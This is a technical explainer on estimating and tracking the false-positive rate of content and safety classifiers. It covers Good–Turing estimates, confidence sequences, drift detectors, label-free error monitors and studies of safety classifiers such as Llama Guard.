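No simulator or curve covers a kind of harmless case that nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing formula estimates how common such cases are:

share of future cases of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / sample size

If 40 kinds of message appear exactly once in a sample of 10,000 harmless messages, about 0.4% of future messages will be of a kind not in the sample. This estimate comes from removing each message in turn and checking whether its kind appears elsewhere in the sample. For 40 of the 10,000 it doesn't, so the chance that one more message is of a new kind is roughly 0.4%. If another 20 kinds appeared exactly twice, the estimate's standard error would be about √(40 + 2 × 20)/10,000, or 0.09 percentage points.

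Suppose an operator uses the 10,000 messages only to list the kinds of request, then tests the classifier separately on each kind. Kinds that don't appear in those messages remain untested, and the classifier might flag every request of those kinds. The overall FPR could then be 0.4%, which is 40,000 times a limit of 1 in 10 million, even if every test was free of errors.

The bound is much lower if the operator ran the finished classifier on the 10,000 messages and found no false positives. Each of the 40 one-off messages was then a test on a new kind. By the rule of three, the FPR on new kinds is at most about 3/40, or 7.5%. 7.5% of 0.4% is 0.03%, the same as the bound from the whole sample. A random sample therefore already allows for unseen kinds, if the developer hasn't tuned the classifier on it.

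The estimate also depends on how the operator sorts messages into kinds. If every distinct wording is its own kind, nearly every kind appears only once and the estimated share is close to 100%, but it falls to zero if the only kinds are "work" and "personal". A useful kind is a group of messages that the classifier treats alike, but it is hard to know in advance which messages those are.

Good–Turing also fails when the domain changes, because it applies only to further draws from the same population. If the service opens in Brazil and a third of its messages arrive in Portuguese, a language absent from the old sample, the formula still gives 0.4%. The operator can count new kinds in the new traffic without labels, but needs an audit to learn how many of them the classifier wrongly flags.

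### What a search for failures can prove

Developers often look for failures by asking people or programs to find harmless inputs that a classifier flags. A single such input proves that these failures exist. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) mentions a clarinet that a weapons detector mistook for a gun, which is enough to refute any claim that these systems flag only weapons. The same article finds little hard data on how they perform. The clarinet and Doritos cases can't be used to estimate how often a detector errs.

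The share of attempts that succeed is no substitute for a rate. If a search program tries 10,000 inputs and the classifier wrongly flags 500, the 5% depends on how the program chooses its inputs. What the search does give is a lower bound:

FPR ≥ sum, over the distinct failures found, of P(x | negative)

The bound is 1 in 2 billion if each of the 500 is an unusual string with a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring in harmless traffic, but it could be several percent if one of them is a common greeting.

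A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of a low failure rate, because another method may find failures that the first missed. Wu and Hilton note that training a model on failures found by one search method often protects it poorly against those found by another.

Finding a failure is most useful when it leads to a measurement. After Kenwood, the district could sample its footage to find how often people hold harmless objects near the hip, then run the classifier on a few thousand such scenes to find how often it flags them. Multiplying the two shares would give the part of the FPR that comes from that kind of scene. Adding similar figures for clarinets and every other known cause would still leave out causes that no search or sample has found.

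## Tracking the rate after deployment

The operator of a deployed classifier can audit its flags every month to check whether the FPR is still within its limit. Each audit can produce a false alarm, which here means a warning that the FPR has risen when it hasn't. If each audit has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 independent audits is 64%.

Adding each month's data to the old data doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a constant rate and recomputed a textbook lower bound as the sample grew to 1,000 cases. The bound had a 10% chance of being wrong at any one sample size, but the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

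### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct together with a stated probability, however often the operator looks. For lower bounds L(1), L(2) and so on, the guarantee is

P(L(t) is above the true rate at any time t) ≤ 5%

One way to build such a sequence is to bet against the claim that the FPR is within its limit. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Every harmless message changes the stake:

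- if the classifier flags it, the stake doubles;
- if the classifier passes it, the stake shrinks by a factor of (1 − 0.002)/(1 − 0.001), or about 0.999.

At an FPR of exactly 0.1%, the average factor is 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × 0.998999 = 1, so the bet is fair. At a lower FPR, the operator loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake in either case has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check the stake after every message and raise an alarm at 20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

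### A monthly audit with an alarm limit

A hospital's chat service receives 5,000 harmless messages a month, and staff read every message the classifier flags. A month with X false positives multiplies the stake by about 2^X / 148.

| Month | False positives | Measured FPR | Stake at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.12% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.20% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.16% | 5.1 |
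| 4 | 10 | 0.20% | 36 |

The alarm comes in month 4. A separate 5% test each month would have raised it in month 2, because the chance of ten or more false positives in a month is 3.2% at an FPR of 0.1%. But over 20 months at that FPR, the separate tests would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm.

Staff can turn the bet into a lower bound by repeating it for every possible limit p, with the factor (1 − 2p)/(1 − p) for a passed message. After month 4, the stake has reached 20 for every limit below 0.103%, so the lower bound on the FPR is 0.103%. A one-off 95% bound from the same 34 false positives in 20,000 messages would be 0.125%. The monthly bound is looser because it has to account for repeated checks.

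This bet works best if the FPR has doubled. If the FPR is below 0.144%, the stake shrinks on average, so the hospital could miss a rise to 0.12% indefinitely. Splitting the opening stake between several bets, some on small increases and some on large ones, reduces that risk. Clustered errors can also cause a false alarm, because ten similar false positives from one user could multiply the stake by 1,024. Counting at most one message per user each month limits this effect.

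A long quiet period also delays the alarm. After a year at 0.05%, the stake would be so small that the FPR would have to stay at 0.2% for about 22 months before the stake reached 20. A new test would typically need two months. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the statistics library glide, shows a similar delay. It simulates an AI assistant whose rate of invented answers passes a limit of 30% in week 18. The library's monitor tracks the average since launch and raises its alarm in week 38, when the true rate is about 55%. In a second simulation, with a steady rate of 28%, intervals computed separately for each week give false alarms in 4 of 50 weeks, and the monitor gives none. But the monitor's confidence level is only 70%, which allows a 30% chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

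The standard remedy for the delay is to start a new test every month and raise an alarm when any test reaches 20. This system will eventually give a false alarm, but the average wait for one is at least 20 months, by a theorem of Lorden that Podkopaev and Ramdas cite. An alarm level of 120 would raise that minimum to ten years. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves that, for a related method, the expected delay is shorter when the error rate rises more.

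### Comparing live errors with the original test

The hospital's limit was a fixed number. Podkopaev and Ramdas also cover alarms for a rise above the tested rate, which is itself only an estimate. For the FPR, their procedure is:

1. Compute an upper bound U on the old FPR from the labelled test negatives, using half of the allowed false-alarm risk.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as a 50% increase.
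3. As labels for new negatives arrive, update a lower confidence sequence L for the average FPR since launch, using the other half of the risk.
4. Raise an alarm when L is above 1.5 × U.

With 5 false positives in 10,000 test negatives, U is 0.117%, so L has to exceed 0.175%. Hoeffding's inequality, a common bound that doesn't account for how rare the errors are, would add 1.4 percentage points to the tested rate and hide almost any realistic increase. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variance of the errors. Labels may also arrive late, and the traffic may keep changing after launch.

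They tested the procedure on a network that reads handwritten digits, setting an alarm to go off if the error rate rose by ten percentage points. They blurred some digits, drew zigzags over others and moved others within the frame. Only the moved digits consistently set off the alarm, although to a person they look the least damaged. A monitor that detects any change in the images could have raised alarms for all three.

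### Alarms that the inputs have changed

Labels are expensive, so many operators instead monitor the inputs or the classifier's scores for changes. A change in either is evidence that the traffic has changed, but the FPR may be the same. Under pure label shift, for example, the distribution of scores changes but the FPR does not.

The FPR can also rise without triggering an alarm. In an earlier example, one kind of security question grew from 0.01% to 1% of harmless messages, which raised the FPR from 0.1% to 1.1%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Here that gap is at most 0.01, but with 10,000 old and 10,000 new scores, a gap must be about 0.019 to be significant at the 5% level. The flag rate would show the change immediately because it rises by a full percentage point. An operator who can monitor only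 one number without labels should choose the flag rate and audit the flags when it jumps.

Repeated checks cause false alarms for input monitors too, and operators often run a separate check for each feature of the data. With 50 independent features and a 1% risk for each, a daily check has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm every day. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compared false alarms from five detectors:

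- the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into bins and compares the share in each;
- the KS test;
- maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD), which compare whole distributions;
- adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell old data from new.

PSI gave frequent false alarms on small batches but became much more stable above about 200 cases. Sampling noise probably caused the false alarms. With ten bins and a large reference set, PSI averages about 9/n for a batch of n cases even when nothing has changed. That is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200, while common alarm levels are 0.1 and 0.2. KS, MMD and LSDD fluctuated at every batch size, though they were more reliable than PSI on small batches. A Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms but often caused real changes to go undetected.

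### A test on four safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a KS monitor on the scores of four safety classifiers, using five types of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 test settings. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts, then 300 prompts of a new type, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. Leong set the alarm threshold using 50 streams without a shift.

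In 694 of the 800 settings (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. It eventually detected the shift in every setting, but in the other 106 it also raised a false alarm, before the shift or on the unshifted stream. With the smaller window, the average detection delay was about 40 prompts. False-alarm rates on the unshifted streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

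Those rates are per stream of 500 prompts. A service with a million messages a day handles 2,000 such streams, so a 2% rate could mean about 40 false alarms a day. Leong also acknowledges that some of the prompts used to set the threshold reappeared in the false-alarm test, so the rates aren't an independent check.

The 86.8% doesn't measure how well the monitor detects a rising FPR, because most of the new prompts were harmful, and even a perfect classifier's scores would change when harmful prompts arrive. In one type of shift, the software cut long texts to 1,000 characters, which accidentally left only harmless wrapping text in 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still raised alarms. The inputs had really changed, but the study didn't measure whether the classifiers wrongly flagged more of them.

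### What adapting the threshold achieved

Leong then ran the monitor on a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. The false-alarm rate of the one classifier tested rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

This adjustment changes the monitor's threshold but not the classifier's, so the FPR on users' messages stays the same. While preparing the data, Leong removed prompts that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. If the creative-writing prompts were as harmless as their source suggests, the classifier had an FPR of about 62% on them, and Leong calibrated the monitor on traffic without those false positives.

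The study also tested a way to adapt the classifier's decisions after an alarm. It used weighted conformal prediction, which gives each prompt a set of plausible labels and abstains if the set doesn't contain exactly one. For three of the four classifiers, old and new prompts were so easy to tell apart that every old prompt received the minimum weight, which made the weights useless. Compressing the classifier's internal representation to 32 numbers helped on jailbreak prompts. The share of prompts whose label set contained the right label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for Google's ShieldGemma, close to the target of 90%. But every prompt after the shift was labeled "harmful", so these results don't measure false positives.

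### Looking for harmful change without labels

Some monitors are designed to raise an alarm only when the classifier is making more errors. Without labels, they have to use a substitute for the errors, so the alarm's reliability depends on how closely that substitute tracks the actual errors.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to estimate the classifier's error on each case. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off that separates large errors from small ones, so that at most 20% of the cases above it actually have small errors. After deployment, they count the new cases above the cut-off, subtract an allowance for those wrongly selected, and apply a confidence sequence to the result. The second model can be quite inaccurate as long as it ranks cases in roughly the right order.

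The method assumes that cases with a small actual error but a high estimated error do not become more common than they were in the labelled data. When the method is used to track false positives, a surge in disguised harmful messages could break this assumption. If the classifier correctly flagged these messages but the second model misclassified them as harmless, the monitor would report a rise in the FPR that had not happened.

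*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* reports that its method detected 83% of the harmful shifts in a test on artificial shifts, and that 11% of its alarms were false. A second test used income classifiers, each trained on US census data from one state and applied to other states and later years. Only about 2% of the alarms in that test were false, but the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts. If such a monitor raises no alarm, that is therefore weak evidence that the error rate hasn't changed.

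Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement instead. Their method works in three stages:

1. Train a classifier whose last layer is a probability distribution, so that drawing from it gives many slightly different sets of predictions.
2. Draw repeated batches of familiar data, and record the highest rate at which any set of predictions disagrees with the main one in each batch.
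3. Compute the same maximum for a batch of new data, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded values.

This method assumes that disagreement rises when the classifier gets worse and stays low when it doesn't. Like the earlier disagreement estimates, it misses errors that all versions share. The 5% risk of a false alarm also applies to each batch, so with weekly checks the chance of at least one false alarm is again 64% after 20 weeks, unless the operator corrects for repeated testing.

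*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that each decision is right from signals such as the classifier's confidence, then compares the average chance on old and new data. It returns "suitable" only if a statistical test shows that accuracy has fallen by no more than a chosen margin. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", so a classifier can't pass merely because the sample is too small to reveal a problem.

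The filter assumes that the estimated probabilities remain calibrated on the new data. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about how the data differ. Calibration is more likely to hold if the new data are a subgroup of the old, such as borrowers with short credit histories. On satellite photos, the filter detected every drop in accuracy of more than three percentage points. Like the earlier accuracy estimates, this is too coarse for tracking an FPR near 0.1%.

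### Correcting a classifier by its own verdict

Error estimates can also change a classifier's decisions. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, add two probes to an existing safety classifier. One reads the classifier's internal state after a "safe" verdict and the other after an "unsafe" verdict. Each estimates the chance that the verdict conflicts with the operator's written policy, and the system reverses the verdict if a conflict is more likely than not. The "regimes" in the title are these two verdicts, not kinds of traffic.

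Only an "unsafe" verdict can be a false positive, so splitting by verdict separates the two kinds of error. Sandoval and Topcu tested three classifiers on two datasets and treated a language model's reading of the policy as the correct label.

| Dataset | Classifier | Agreement with the policy | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% to 92.6% | 4.9% to 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 90.6% to 93.2% | 12.0% to 6.7% |
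| PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver | 78.7% to 92.0% | 1.8% to 8.8% |
| WildGuardMix | Llama Guard 3 | 92.3% to 94.3% | 4.1% to 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | 93.2% to 94.5% | 3.8% to 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix | Beaver | 89.8% to 93.3% | 0.5% to 2.8% |

Agreement improved in all six cases, but the FPR rose in three of them. For Beaver it rose about fivefold on each dataset, because the probes caught many harmful items that had been missed but also blocked more harmless ones. An operator who tracked only agreement would have recorded these changes as clear improvements.

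The same probes serve as a monitor. When Sandoval and Topcu gradually added harmless items that Llama Guard wrongly blocks, the monitor raised an alarm in every run, when these items made up a median of about 6% of traffic. By then, the added items had raised the classifier's uncorrected FPR by at least five percentage points. On unchanged traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs (15.6%), within the 30% that the researchers had chosen to allow.

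After an alarm, people label some of the new traffic and retrain the probes. The system accepts the retrained probes if the FPR on held-out data is no more than five percentage points above its earlier value, a tolerance far too wide for a service with a limit of 0.1%. It then resets the monitor on traffic that includes the new material. In tests with successive changes, two later changes went undetected because the earlier ones had become part of normal traffic. After a reset, operators should therefore keep comparing the FPR with the original limit, because a series of small increases could otherwise go unnoticed.

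### Appeals and complaints

Appeals are cheap evidence about false positives, but their number depends on people as well as on the classifier:

successful appeals = false positives × share of wrongly flagged people who appeal × share of those appeals that reviewers uphold

Suppose a service has 4,000 false positives a month, 5% of the people affected appeal, and reviewers uphold all 200 appeals. If the service adds a visible appeal button and the share of people who appeal doubles, successful appeals rise to 400 with the same FPR. If the FPR doubles but half of the people who would have appealed no longer bother, successful appeals stay at 200.

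The share of false positives that people report probably also differs between groups. People who write confidently in the service's main language may appeal more often than others, and someone whose photo was a false match in a police search may never find out. Equal numbers of complaints are therefore poor evidence of equal false-positive rates. Successful appeals do give a minimum count of false positives, and reading them can reveal a kind of error that reviewers can then look for in a random sample.

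An operator can use appeals to help estimate the FPR by recording which people in a random audit of flags also appealed. If the audit finds 320 harmless messages and 16 of the senders appealed, the appeal share is 5%, with a 95% interval from 3.1% to 8.0%. If a later month has 300 successful appeals, the operator would estimate about 6,000 false positives, with a range from 3,800 to 9,700 due to uncertainty in the appeal share alone. This range also assumes that people appeal as readily as they did during the audit.

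### Users who change their behaviour

Blocking a message can change what the user does next, and therefore the mix of messages the classifier receives. In the earlier example of an AI company, the classifier served security users worst, and their work accounted for most of the false positives. If half of these users give up and leave, the overall FPR falls from 0.30% to 0.18%, even though the classifier hasn't improved.

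Users who stay may raise or lower the measured false-positive rate. If everyone resends a wrongly flagged message twice without changes and the classifier flags it each time, the number of false positives triples. If users learn to avoid words such as "exploit", the rate falls, but they have to work around the classifier. The operator can count first attempts separately from repeats and track how many users return after a flag.

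Keeping a fixed set of labelled harmless messages from before launch also helps. If the classifier and threshold stay the same, the FPR on that set can't change, so a fall in the FPR on live traffic must come from the messages or the labelling. The old set can't replace a live sample, because it contains none of the new kinds of message.

### When a new measurement begins

A retuned threshold, an updated model or a new labelling rule changes what the operator is measuring. For example, Anthropic's update to Fable 5's biology safeguards changed both the classifier and the rules. False positives from before such a change shouldn't count towards the new version's rate, and a betting test should restart with a stake of 1.

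If the threshold is raised, the old upper bound on the FPR still holds for the same traffic, because the classifier flags a subset of what it flagged before. The new rate may be much lower, though. If the threshold is lowered, reviewers can reuse the old results and audit only the messages that score between the two thresholds. The new FPR is the old one plus the fraction of all harmless messages that score in that range. If the model is updated, the old results can't be reused this way, because the update can change the score of every message.

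Frequent updates bring back the problem of repeated tests. If an operator releases a new version every month and allows each a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk over a year can reach 46%. One solution is to divide a total risk of 5% among the versions. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way to do this for repeated tests, giving the i-th test a share proportional to 1/i². Applied to versions, this gives 3.0% to the first, 0.76% to the second and 0.34% to the third, and the total never exceeds 5%, no matter how many versions follow. But later versions need much stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

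A before-and-after comparison can also exaggerate the benefit of an update. If the hospital's true FPR is 0.1% and staff retune the classifier after a month with ten false positives, they should expect five on average the following month even if the retuning did nothing. Staff can avoid this error by running the old and new versions on the same new messages and auditing every message that either one flags, using the same labelling rule for both.
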